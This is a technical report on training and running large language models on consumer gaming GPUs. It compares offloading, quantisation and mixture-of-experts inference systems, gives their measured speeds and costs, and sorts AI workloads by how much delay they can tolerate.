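With 16 sequences, the GPU finishes first and waits. The two sides take equal time at about 21 sequences, or 21,000 tokens, which is four times the batch that the link alone would require. A batch of that size fits on a 24-gigabyte card, since one layer's activations for 21,000 tokens take up less than 3 gigabytes in a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

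Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Each token uses only a small part of such a model, but a large batch usually uses all of it, so the link carries every weight while the GPU does only a fraction of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would require. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, which raises the forward-pass threshold on an RTX 4090 from about 5,200 tokens to about 55,000.

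Disks are slower still. At 7 gigabytes a second, which is typical of a fast solid-state drive, an RTX 4090 would have to process more than 23,000 tokens for computation to take as long as transferring the weights. Yang and Wen therefore keep the weights in host memory and put only activations and Adam's optimizer states on disk.

Several cards in one server compete for the same host memory and CPU. *SlideDP* (Yang, Lin et al., 2026) measured how fast a large layer loaded onto A800s, which are data-centre chips. One GPU alone received 15.6 gigabytes a second, but two at once received only 8.7 each. At the slower rate, an RTX 4090 would need to process about 19,000 tokens each time it loaded a layer for the computation to take as long as the transfer. Doubling the CPU cores from 16 to 32 made the CPU's updates only about 10% faster.

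Software can remove much of this competition. SlideDP can send each layer from host memory once, divided among the GPUs, and combine their gradients before returning them. When Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on eight A800s instead of four, with the same total batch size, SlideDP's step time fell from 29.6 to 15.3 seconds, while that of Yang and Wen's older system stayed near 43 seconds. The SlideDP group also fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s.

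### Using fewer bits

Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory, and on recent cards it also speeds up the arithmetic. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes training software for gaming cards that does most of its matrix multiplication in 8 bits. The software stores the master weights and Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32, and rounds them up or down at random so that, on average, rounding doesn't erase small updates.

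With these savings, recomputation and offloading, LLMQ can train a seven-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The computer needs about 54 gigabytes of host memory, or less than 8 bytes per parameter. On larger models, 8-bit arithmetic is about 50% faster than 16-bit. It is not twice as fast because some calculations stay in 16 bits and converting between formats takes time.

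Models trained in 8-bit precision seem to be as good as those trained in 16-bit, at least after short runs. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens at each precision, and with the better of two 8-bit formats, its error closely followed the 16-bit version's. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on school mathematics problems, which raised its score without worked examples from 6% to about 36% at either precision. But they acknowledge that low-precision methods that work in short runs sometimes fail in longer ones.

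### Training only a few weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the memory use of training by keeping the original weights fixed. It adds two thin matrices beside each large weight matrix and trains only those. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the thin matrices measure 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. Together they have about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

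The frozen weights need no gradients, master copy or running averages, so they take up 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. An eight-billion-parameter model then takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 4090. Arithmetic falls by less, from about six operations per parameter and token to four, because the GPU no longer calculates corrections for the frozen weights but still has to pass gradients back through every layer.

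LoRA can adapt an existing model but not pre-train one from scratch. Yang and Wen also cite several studies in which it did worse than full fine-tuning on specialised tasks. It is most useful to someone who already has a capable open model and wants to change its behaviour.

### RoundPipe: eight gaming cards against eight A800s

Luo, Gao and colleagues built RoundPipe for servers with several gaming cards. Earlier pipeline systems, including Mobius, assign each group of layers to a particular card. The groups rarely take the same amount of time to run, partly because the output layer is so large, so the faster cards have to wait for the slowest. This waiting can waste up to 30% of the cards' time.

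RoundPipe keeps the whole model in host memory, so any card can process any group of layers, and it assigns the groups to the cards in turn. A layer's backward pass, including recomputation, takes about three times as long as its forward pass. RoundPipe therefore typically puts three layers in each forward group and one in each backward group, so that all groups take roughly the same time.

The remaining idle time comes from filling and emptying the pipeline. With N cards, S groups and a batch divided into M portions, the idle share is N(N − 1) / (MS + N(N − 1)). For eight cards, 16 portions and a 32-layer model, RoundPipe would have about 43 groups and an idle share of 7.5%. An older schedule with 32 groups would have an idle share of 9.9% if the groups were equal, but they are not, so the share is higher in practice.

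RoundPipe can also start the next step before the CPU has finished updating the weights, which removes most of the remaining gaps. The GPU then works with weights that are one update out of date. Earlier studies found that this does not harm training, though it departs from the standard method. With this early start, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing software on eight RTX 4090s, compared with 1.15 to 1.63 times without it.

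According to Luo, Gao and colleagues, eight RTX 4090 gaming cards running RoundPipe reach at least 76% of the speed of eight A800s running existing software. The A800 is a version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between GPUs. Because the two servers run different software, better software might explain the gaming cards' result. On the A800s, RoundPipe is up to 1.47 times as fast as the alternatives.

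RoundPipe's *Large DNNs training framework for consumer GPUs*, the project's download page, lists speeds for the same software on both servers:

| Model | Eight RTX 4090s (tokens/s) | Eight A800s (tokens/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65,417 | 84,692 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24,275 | 28,427 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,516 | 6,301 | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B, LoRA only | 1,820 | 1,796 | 101% |

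The claim holds up in this test. RoundPipe helps the A800s most with large models, where the gaming cards had a comfortable margin. The 76% comes from the smallest model, for which RoundPipe and the older software are about equally fast on A800s.

The ratios are still surprisingly high, since an RTX 4090 has only 53% of an A800's 16-bit arithmetic rate if it keeps totals in 32 bits. A single RTX 4090 trains the 32-billion-parameter model at 740 tokens a second. At eight operations per parameter and token, that is about 189 trillion operations a second, more than the card's official peak of 165 trillion with 32-bit totals. The PyTorch forum post *Slow fp16 GEMM on 4090* reports a measured rate of 169 trillion. RoundPipe therefore probably keeps some totals in 16 bits, which raises the card's peak to 330 trillion but may reduce accuracy.

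LLMQ, which uses neither that shortcut nor delayed updates, trains a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision at 2,200 tokens a second on four RTX 4090s. If doubling the cards doubled the speed, eight would process 4,400 tokens a second, which is 70% of RoundPipe's speed on the A800s. A cautious buyer might therefore expect about 70% instead of 88% for a model of this size.

The choice of accelerator to compare against matters more. The A800 is from a generation Nvidia introduced in 2020, and an H200 has 3.2 times its peak arithmetic rate. If H200s ran RoundPipe as efficiently as A800s do, eight RTX 4090s would reach 24–28% of the speed of eight H200s. Compared with Blackwell Ultra chips, the figure would be about 10%.

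The gaming cards do better on cost. Luo, Gao and colleagues price their RTX 4090 server at $2.32 an hour and the A800 server at $8.16. At those rates, training Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens with the fastest software for each server costs about $27 on the RTX 4090s and $78 on the A800s.

RoundPipe needs about 20 bytes of host memory per parameter because it keeps extra copies of the weights and gradients. The minimum is 161 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B and 652 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B. Adapting the 235-billion-parameter model with LoRA takes 502 gigabytes. Yang and Wen put the maximum for a consumer desktop at 256 gigabytes, so the two larger jobs need a server fitted with gaming cards. One group working on offloading estimates that memory costs $5–12 per gigabyte. At that price, 652 gigabytes would cost between $3,300 and $7,800, though memory prices in 2026 may be higher.

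### LLMQ: workstations and mid-range cards

LLMQ is for smaller machines than RoundPipe's eight-card server. Schultheis and Alistarh measured these speeds with 8-bit arithmetic, in tokens per second:

| Parameters | One RTX 5060 Ti | One RTX 4090 | Four RTX 4090s | Four L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5,700 | 20,000 | 71,000 | 81,000 |
| 7 billion | 1,400 | 4,300 | 16,500 | 21,000 |
| 14 billion | – | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10,000 |
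| 32 billion | – | – | 3,400 | 4,200 |

The L40S, a professional card, has a much higher peak rate than the RTX 4090 but was only 14–28% faster in these tests, apparently because it reached its power or temperature limit.

The four RTX 4090s used between 51% and 60% of their peak arithmetic rate for the model's own calculations. That is well above the 15–35% that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training, although four cards in one machine need far less coordination than thousands in a data centre. The RTX 5060 Ti reached about 70%. It has roughly a third of the RTX 4090's arithmetic rate and the same PCIe bandwidth, so it needs only a third as many tokens to keep it computing during a transfer.

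Much of LLMQ's speed on several cards comes from how it moves data. Data passing between gaming cards normally goes through host memory anyway, so LLMQ leaves the weights there after the first pass, and the cards read them from there again instead of fetching them from each other. It also uses the cards' dedicated copying circuits, which leaves the arithmetic units free. The four cards trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens a second with Nvidia's standard communication library and at 7,800 with direct copying.

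Schultheis and Alistarh also tried a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine whose processor and GPU share 128 gigabytes of memory. It can hold a seven-billion-parameter model without offloading, but trained it at only 2,400 tokens a second, little more than half the speed of an RTX 4090. Its memory bandwidth is 300 gigabytes a second, less than a third of the RTX 4090's. For training, a fast GPU with little memory seems better than a slower one with more, provided data reaches the fast one efficiently.

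### MegaTrain: over 100 billion parameters on one GPU

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200 GPU by streaming one layer at a time from host memory. The server had 1.5 terabytes of host memory. MegaTrain keeps no separate 32-bit master copy of the weights but still needs at least 12 bytes per parameter, so a model of this size takes up at least 1.44 terabytes, nearly all of that memory.

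The experiments show that a model's depth has little effect on how much GPU memory it needs. When Yuan, Sun and colleagues increased a model from 28 layers to 180, or from 7.6 to 43 billion parameters, the memory allocated on the GPU stayed at 3.83 gigabytes. Widening the layers did raise the allocation, to 21.8 gigabytes at three times the width and 36 gigabytes at four times, which is too much for an RTX 5090.

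The largest model they trained on a gaming card, a 24-gigabyte RTX 3090, had 14 billion parameters. It ran at 341 tokens a second, about 21% of the peak rate they list for the card. They report that this took 104 gigabytes of host memory, but their own rule of 12 bytes per parameter gives 168, so if that rule is right, 104 can't be the total. Yang and Wen used a similar design to fine-tune models of more than 123 billion parameters on one RTX 4090, though they claim near-full speed only up to 24 billion on a desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory.

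Offloading does not appear to make the model worse. After training on mathematics problems, MegaTrain's seven-billion-parameter model answered 88.99% of test questions correctly, compared with 88.91% for the same model trained entirely on a GPU. This is expected, because moving numbers to host memory doesn't change their values.

Streaming also makes poor use of a fast chip. MegaTrain sustained a little over 250 trillion operations a second with a 32-billion-parameter model on a GH200, which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU and a very fast link to host memory. That is about 1,300 tokens a second, less than twice RoundPipe's speed on one RTX 4090. Someone with enough accelerators to hold the whole model would have little reason to train this way.

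### Fitting a model and finishing its training

These systems make it possible to train models that a gaming card could not otherwise hold. They do not reduce the arithmetic in a training run, and recomputation adds to it. At RoundPipe's measured speeds, one server with eight RTX 4090s would take this long for full training:

| Model | 100 million tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
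|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25 minutes | 177 days | 7.3 years |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 minutes | 1.3 years | 20 years |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 hours | 5.7 years | 86 years |

The server can fine-tune even the largest of these models on a hundred million tokens, a substantial fine-tuning dataset, in an afternoon. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about fifteen trillion tokens, judging by the run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Repeating that run on the same server would take nearly 190 years.

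Someone with a few consumer GPUs could train a small model in weeks or months. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that four RTX 4090s could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. The Puro-2B run used 22,514 card-hours, which would have taken a single server with eight RTX 5090s about 117 days.

The RTX 3090 in MegaTrain would need 3.4 days to fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and 93 years to pre-train it on a trillion. Only more or faster GPUs can shorten these jobs; more host memory would not. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in ninety days would take about 350 of the eight-card servers, or 2,800 RTX 4090s, even if connecting them caused no slowdown.

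## Running large models on consumer machines

A trained model takes up 2 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision and about half a byte at 4-bit, compared with the 16 bytes that training needs. The obstacle is decode, which reads the weights again for every token. Keeping the weights in slow memory adds little time to a well-organised training run, but it can make generating an answer very slow.

### The ceiling on decode speed

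The ceiling for one user is still bandwidth divided by the weights read, but some models read only part of their weights for each token:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / (parameters used per token × bytes per parameter)

Epoch AI takes 0.54 bytes per parameter as typical for 4-bit models. That gives these ceilings:

| 4-bit model and where its weights are | Read per token | Bandwidth | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
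|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, in an RTX 5090's memory | 17.3 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 104 |
| The same model, fetched over PCIe 5.0 | 17.3 GB | 64 GB/s | 3.7 |
| 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active, in host memory | 20 GB | 440 GB/s | 22 |
| 671 billion parameters, all active, in host memory | 362 GB | 440 GB/s | 1.2 |

The 440 gigabytes a second is what Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, measured on a server with two Intel processors.

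Fetching the 32-billion-parameter model's weights over PCIe makes it 28 times slower. The much larger model does better because it is a mixture of experts. In each layer, a router picks a few small sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and the machine can skip the rest. DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version R1, the models in the third row, use about an eighteenth of their weights for each token.

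Speculative decoding can exceed this limit. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights once instead of once per token. The gain is probably smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because each proposed token may need different experts' weights.

### Storing weights in four bits

Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The software divides each group of sixteen numbers by a shared scale factor, so that the largest fits this range, and rounds each result to the nearest of these values. The scale factor takes 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

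Rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann compared NVFP4 with W4A16, which rounds only the weights and calculates in 16 bits. They evaluated both on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and test | 16-bit | W4A16 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 77.3% | – | 75.1% |
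| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.0% | – | 87.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, MMLU | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemma3-12B, GSM8K | 82.5% | 82.0% | 78.9% |

A loss of two to four points is more than the roughly 1% that Nvidia describes, although Nvidia compares its format with 8-bit rather than 16-bit versions.

Storing weights in fewer bits also raises speed less than the bandwidth ceiling suggests. With eight requests at once and prompts of 8,000 tokens, an RTX 5090 ran Qwen3-8B at 260 tokens a second in 16 bits, 314 in W4A16 and 411 in NVFP4. The two 4-bit formats read about a quarter of the bytes but didn't quadruple the speed, presumably because the card spent much of its time processing prompts, where arithmetic limits speed. NVFP4 speeds up that arithmetic too, and it cut the card's energy use per token by 41%.

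### Measured speeds on three gaming cards

Knoop and Holtmann tested four open models on the RTX 5060 Ti (about $500), the RTX 5070 Ti ($900) and the RTX 5090 ($2,000), singly and in pairs. They tried 79 combinations of model, number format, prompt length and load. These are their results for Qwen3-8B in NVFP4:

| Measurement | RTX 5060 Ti | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5090 | Two RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
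| **Short prompts, 64 requests at once** | | | | |
| Tokens per second | 1,798 | 2,899 | 4,678 | 4,466 |
| Wait for first token | 0.35 s | 0.24 s | 0.13 s | 0.17 s |
| Watt-hours per million tokens | 20 | 19 | 18 | 32 |
| **8,000-token prompts, 8 requests at once** | | | | |
| Tokens per second | 115 | 211 | 411 | 530 |
| Wait for first token | 9.7 s | 5.2 s | 0.45 s | 0.62 s |
| Watt-hours per million tokens | 298 | 275 | 239 | 330 |

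The energy figures cover only the GPUs. The rest of the computer and its cooling would add 20–40%.

For short prompts, the cheapest card, the RTX 5060 Ti, gives the most output per dollar. It has a long wait on longer prompts, probably because requests queue for memory. Adding a second card cut the wait from 9.7 to 2.6 seconds, a larger drop than doubling the computing power would explain.

A second RTX 5090 adds little speed because the two cards have to exchange data over PCIe within every layer. On short prompts, the pair was slower than one card. The main reason to buy a second card is to fit larger models or longer prompts.

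Larger models are much slower. Gemma3-27B, which uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, produced 112 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 across four requests with 8,000-token prompts. By the formula, a single user could get up to 123. The time spent reading prompts again explains the difference. Reading each one in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 2.1 of the roughly 4.6 seconds the card averaged per 512-token answer. With 32,000-token prompts and NVFP4, the first token took 50 seconds to arrive. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture of experts, produced 320 tokens a second across four requests with 8,000-token prompts.

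### How far behind the frontier?

Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models that fit on one gaming card trail the best models of any kind. It assumed 4-bit weights and 8,000 tokens of text, under which an RTX 4090 can run a model of up to about 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of up to about 40 billion. It fitted a trend line to the top scores in each group and measured the average distance between the two lines.

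| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people choosing between two answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%.

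Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest. The gap is widest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, which is consistent with that concern.

Quantisation may also lengthen the lag. The scores come from testing services and developers, who probably ran many of the models at higher precision than 4 bits. The best GPQA-Diamond score rose by about two points a month between mid-2023 and August 2025, so a loss of two to four points from quantisation would add a month or two to the lag.

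Long answers also require more memory, because a model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache as it writes. Epoch AI estimates that this cache takes up about 7 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens and 16 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens, the average output length of some reasoning models. With the larger cache, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 35 gigabytes, more than an RTX 5090 has. However, Epoch AI counts only models that fit entirely on the card, and offloading would let larger ones run at lower speed.

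The newest models in the comparison date from August 2025, so the results may not hold for 2026. The gap on LM Arena was closing, since the small models gained 125 points a year and the frontier models gained 80.

### Keeping the experts in host memory

The largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters. KTransformers, a system by Chen and colleagues, splits such a model by how often each part runs. The GPU holds the parts that every token uses, which in DeepSeek-V3 come to about 17 billion parameters. The other 654 billion belong to the experts and stay in host memory.

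The server's processors also do the experts' calculations. Copying the chosen experts to the GPU would limit the system to at most three tokens a second, because each token requires about 11 gigabytes of weights and the PCIe 4.0 link carries 32 gigabytes a second. The processors can read the same weights at up to 440 gigabytes a second, and only small intermediate results have to cross the link.

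Much of the remaining loss comes from waiting. In an older system, Fiddler, the processor sent the GPU more than 7,000 instructions for each token, and issuing them accounted for 73% of the GPU's time. KTransformers bundles them into one. The GPU and the processors also tend to wait for each other, because each layer needs the previous layer's result. Chen and colleagues therefore let some experts finish late and add their output one layer later, which raised decode speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 33%. Delaying six of the eight chosen experts lowered the average score on a broad test by 0.5%, while leaving those six out lowered it by 13.3%.

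Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, put KTransformers at about 16 tokens a second on 4-bit DeepSeek-V3, or 22 when it changes how the model uses its experts. They calculate that the slower figure uses only about half of the available memory bandwidth. Their own system, with two AMD server processors, 1.15 terabytes of host memory and two RTX 5090s, reached these speeds for one user:

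| Model | Number format | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 4-bit | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 8-bit, as released | 21.5 |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion parameters | 8-bit, as released | 22.4 |

That is faster than most people read, and the 8-bit models lose nothing to further compression. On two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues' versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored within about 1.2 points of the developers' published results. Speed also held up fairly well on long texts, and DeepSeek-R1 still ran at about 20 tokens a second after 32,000 tokens.

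This machine could reach about 38 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 in 8 bits, according to the bandwidth formula, because reading the experts from host memory takes 17 milliseconds per token and reading the rest on the GPU takes 9. Better software might therefore still make it considerably faster.

The machine that Wang and colleagues call commodity hardware has 24 memory channels with a combined bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes a second. An ordinary desktop has two channels, or about 100 gigabytes a second with the same memory. DeepSeek-R1 needs 404 gigabytes of memory even in the 4-bit version they tested, well over the 256 gigabytes that Yang and Wen give as the desktop maximum, so a buyer would need a server board and server processors.

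Still, none of these parts is an AI accelerator. Holding the 8-bit weights alone would take at least five H200s or 21 RTX 5090s. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 a gigabyte and accelerator memory at about $30, so 1.15 terabytes of server memory would cost roughly $3,500. At the $5–12 a gigabyte mentioned earlier, it would cost $6,000–14,000.

This kind of software is also becoming easier to use. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes adding KTransformers' CPU kernels to SGLang, an established program for serving models. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) describes Apex, a newer system that assigns each expert to the CPU or the GPU while the model runs. On a personal computer, speed also depends on which other programs are running, a problem that *Automated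 Tensor Scheduling for Hybrid CPU-GPU LLM Inference on Consumer Devices* (2026) addresses.

### Reading long prompts

Server processors are fast enough for generating tokens (decode) but slow at processing the prompt (prefill), which needs much more arithmetic. KTransformers takes around 20 seconds to process an 8,000-token prompt with DeepSeek-V3, and Wang and colleagues estimate about 100 seconds for 32,000 tokens.

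The solution, as in training, is to stream the experts through the GPU while it calculates, so that each transfer serves thousands of tokens. One RTX 5090 can then process 32,000 input tokens in 30 seconds, and two can process 45,000 in the same time.

Even a short prompt would take about ten seconds this way on one card, because all 654 gigabytes of experts must cross a link that carries 64 gigabytes a second. Wang and colleagues therefore run prompts of up to 4,000 tokens on the processors. A wait of ten to thirty seconds may be acceptable for a question about a long document, but it is more of a nuisance for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and reads new files or web pages along the way.

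### Disks and desktops with shared memory

A buyer without enough host memory could leave the experts on a solid-state disk. At 7 gigabytes a second, reading 11 gigabytes takes 1.6 seconds per token, and a 20,000-token answer would take almost nine hours. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would shorten this, but DeepSeek trains its models to use their experts fairly evenly, so no small set accounts for most of the reads.

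Some desktops instead give the processor and GPU one large shared memory. One example is the DGX Spark, which Schultheis and Alistarh found slow for training. Its 128 gigabytes can hold a 4-bit model of about 200 billion parameters. Its bandwidth of about 300 gigabytes a second limits a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for each token to at most 8 tokens a second, and a mixture of experts with 16 billion active parameters to at most 35.

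Linking several of these machines adds memory, but not necessarily speed. Four could hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per weight. If each held a different set of layers, every token would pass through the machines in turn, and the ceiling would stay at 15 tokens a second however many machines were linked. Splitting every layer across all four would let them read the weights at the same time and raise the ceiling to 60, but they would have to exchange data about 120 times per token. If each exchange took a tenth of a millisecond, the ceiling would fall to about 35.

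### Moving knowledge into cheap memory

Model designers can also reduce the need for fast memory. Engram, a design that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, stores part of a model's knowledge in a large lookup table. At certain layers, the software converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers and fetches those rows from the table. The model then adds them to its calculation, weighting them by context.

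The software can start fetching rows from the table before the layer needs them, because the row numbers depend only on the text. It can't fetch experts this early, because the router chooses them only when the calculation reaches their layer. The table also needs a lot of storage but very little calculation, so *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes it as well suited to cheaper, slower memory.

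DeepSeek's paper *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that adding a 100-billion-parameter table stored in host memory slowed a four-billion-parameter model by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens a second. An eight-billion-parameter model slowed by 2.8%.

This test ran on an H800, a data-centre chip, with 512 texts to process. The result should also hold on a gaming card, because the transfers are tiny. In DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash model, the lookups come to about 12 kilobytes per token, nearly a million times less than the experts KTransformers reads for DeepSeek-V3. Even a disk may be fast enough. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) cites software that already moves these tables to disk on machines with little memory.

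DeepSeek's researchers trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each on the same text, and gave one a 5.7-billion-parameter table in place of some experts. The model with the table scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other. When they switched the table off, the model kept 29% of its score on a trivia test but 93% on a reading test, so the table seems to hold mainly facts.

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has 196 billion parameters in such tables and 552 billion elsewhere. About a quarter of the model can therefore sit in cheap memory while barely slowing it down, but the rest needs faster memory. In 4 bits, the rest would take up about 298 gigabytes, which is too much for a desktop. In 3 bits, it would take up 207 gigabytes, which fits if the tables are on disk, but the model would lose more accuracy.

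*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes two other features that suit small machines. The model uses only 16 billion parameters to generate each token, so a desktop with two memory channels could run the 3-bit version at up to about 17 tokens a second. The part of its key-value cache that grows with the text uses 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Epoch AI's assumption for gaming-card models implies roughly 870 kilobytes per token.

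DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed frontier models on several standard agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. These are the developer's own results, and the caveat about benchmark tuning may apply here too. If the results are roughly right, someone with a well-equipped server, or perhaps a desktop, can privately run a model not far behind the best.

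### Many users and many agents

The speeds for the largest models are for one user. When Wang and colleagues gave their machine six requests at once, its total output rose by a factor of only 1.61, to about 35 tokens a second, or fewer than 6 for each request.

Serving several users at once normally reduces the reading of weights per user, but with a mixture-of-experts model the saving is small for small groups. DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer for every token. If the experts were chosen at random, one token for each of six users would require 48 selections covering about 44 different experts, so the machine would read almost as much as if it served each user separately. Most of the gain that Wang and colleagues still got probably comes from the GPU working on some requests while the CPUs work on others.

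Large operators avoid the problem by batching thousands of requests, so that every expert has plenty of tokens to process. Small models don't have the problem either. For example, an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B served 128 short requests at 54 tokens a second each.

The limit matters most for agents. Generating 20,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 15 minutes on Wang and colleagues' machine when one agent uses it, and almost an hour when six share it. Running continuously, the machine would produce only about three million tokens a day. Running a thousand agents at 20 tokens a second each would take about a thousand of these machines, with more than a petabyte of memory in total.

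## Which jobs can wait, and for how long

Slow hardware is good enough for some AI jobs but not for others, depending on which kind of speed the job needs. Latency is the time one request takes, throughput is the number of tokens a machine produces per second across all its requests, and completion time is how long the whole job takes.

If a job consists of many independent requests, its completion time is roughly the total number of tokens divided by throughput, and the latency of each request hardly matters. Suppose a retailer wants a million product descriptions of 500 tokens each. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports 4,678 tokens a second for an RTX 5090 running Qwen3-8B, so one card would take about 30 hours. Two cards, each with its own copy of the model, would take about 15 hours and would not need to be linked.

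If each request depends on the previous answer, completion time is the sum of the latencies, and extra machines don't help. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens in each of 200 steps has to write 400,000 tokens in sequence. That takes five hours at 22 tokens a second, about what the server with two RTX 5090s reached with DeepSeek-R1. It takes 44 minutes at 152 tokens a second, which *Inference economics of language models* calculates as the maximum for Llama 3 70B on linked H100s.

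### How batching turns delay into throughput

When many answers share each reading of the weights, a chip's total output rises but each answer slows down. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, by Erfan Miahi of Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet, reports measurements of this on an Apple desktop chip. With 16 answers in progress, the chip produced 200 tokens a second in total, or 12.5 for each answer. With 128, the total rose to 428 and the rate for each answer fell to 3.3. A 1,000-token answer would take 80 seconds in the small batch and about five minutes in the large one.

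Larger batches increase throughput only up to a point. Miahi's model answered questions over several turns, and generating more than 64 answers at once did not increase the number it completed per hour, because reading prompts took up a growing share of the time. Memory also limits batch size, since each answer in progress needs its own key-value cache.

Operators can also fill quiet hours with jobs that customers don't need right away. According to Dborin's *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, most companies that sell access to models offer a cheaper tier for this work, often at half price for delivery within 24 hours.

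### Sorting AI work by delay

The delays in this table are rough judgements, since they depend on who is waiting and why.

| Work | Delay it can bear | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Live chat | About a second before the first word | A person is waiting |
| One agent on a long task | Seconds per step | Delays add up over hundreds of steps |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | Tens of minutes | The model changes in the meantime |
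| Evaluating a model | Hours to days | The developer's schedule |
| Bulk document processing | Hours to days | The customer's deadline |
| Synthetic training data | Days to weeks | The start of the next training run |
| Pre-training | Months | Better hardware and methods arrive |

A large share of commercial work can wait. In *EcoServe*, Li, Hu and colleagues examined records from two generative AI services in the cloud and found that offline batch work took up as much as 55% of serving capacity. That is a maximum from two services, and AI agents may since have raised the share of urgent work. Still, moving batch jobs to slower machines could free a good part of an operator's accelerators for customers who need quick answers.

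### Gaming cards against the H100

Two companies have compared RTX 4090s with H100s for this kind of work, and both have a commercial interest in the result. One is io.net, which rents out RTX 4090s, according to its page *Should I use an H100 or RTX 4090 for AI inference?* It published the 2025 conference paper *Idle Consumer GPUs as a Complement to Enterprise Hardware for LLM Inference*, whose lead author, Aline Almeida, heads research at the IOG Foundation. According to Peck, in *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs*, clusters of four RTX 4090s reached 62–78% of H100 throughput at about half the cost, producing a million tokens for 11 to 15 cents.

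The RTX 4090 gaming cards responded more slowly than the H100, which began at least 99% of its answers within 55 milliseconds, even under heavier load. The study recommends the RTX 4090 clusters for work that can tolerate delays of 200–500 milliseconds in the slowest cases. Many people would accept a half-second wait in a chat, so the delay seems mild on this evidence, although long prompts can make it much worse.

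The study claims cost savings of up to 75% for batch jobs, but its throughput figures support a smaller saving. The gaming cards produced 62–78% of the H100's output for half the money, which lowers the cost per token by 19–36%. A 75% saving would require the cards to cost less than a fifth as much as the H100, so that figure must come from a different comparison. The H100 also used less energy per token.

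The other company is Doubleword, which is building a service for batch work. Dborin, its founder, rented four RTX 4090s for the price of one H100, to within a cent an hour, and ran a separate copy of a small model on each. With 500 requests at once, the results were:

| Measurement | Four RTX 4090s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a single request | 2.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Output tokens per second | 23,600 | 13,800 |
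| Cost per million output tokens | $0.024 | $0.039 |

A job of a billion output tokens would take the gaming cards about 12 hours and the H100 about 20. The 38% saving per token is close to the highest saving that io.net's throughput figures imply, but less than the halving claimed in Dborin's subtitle.

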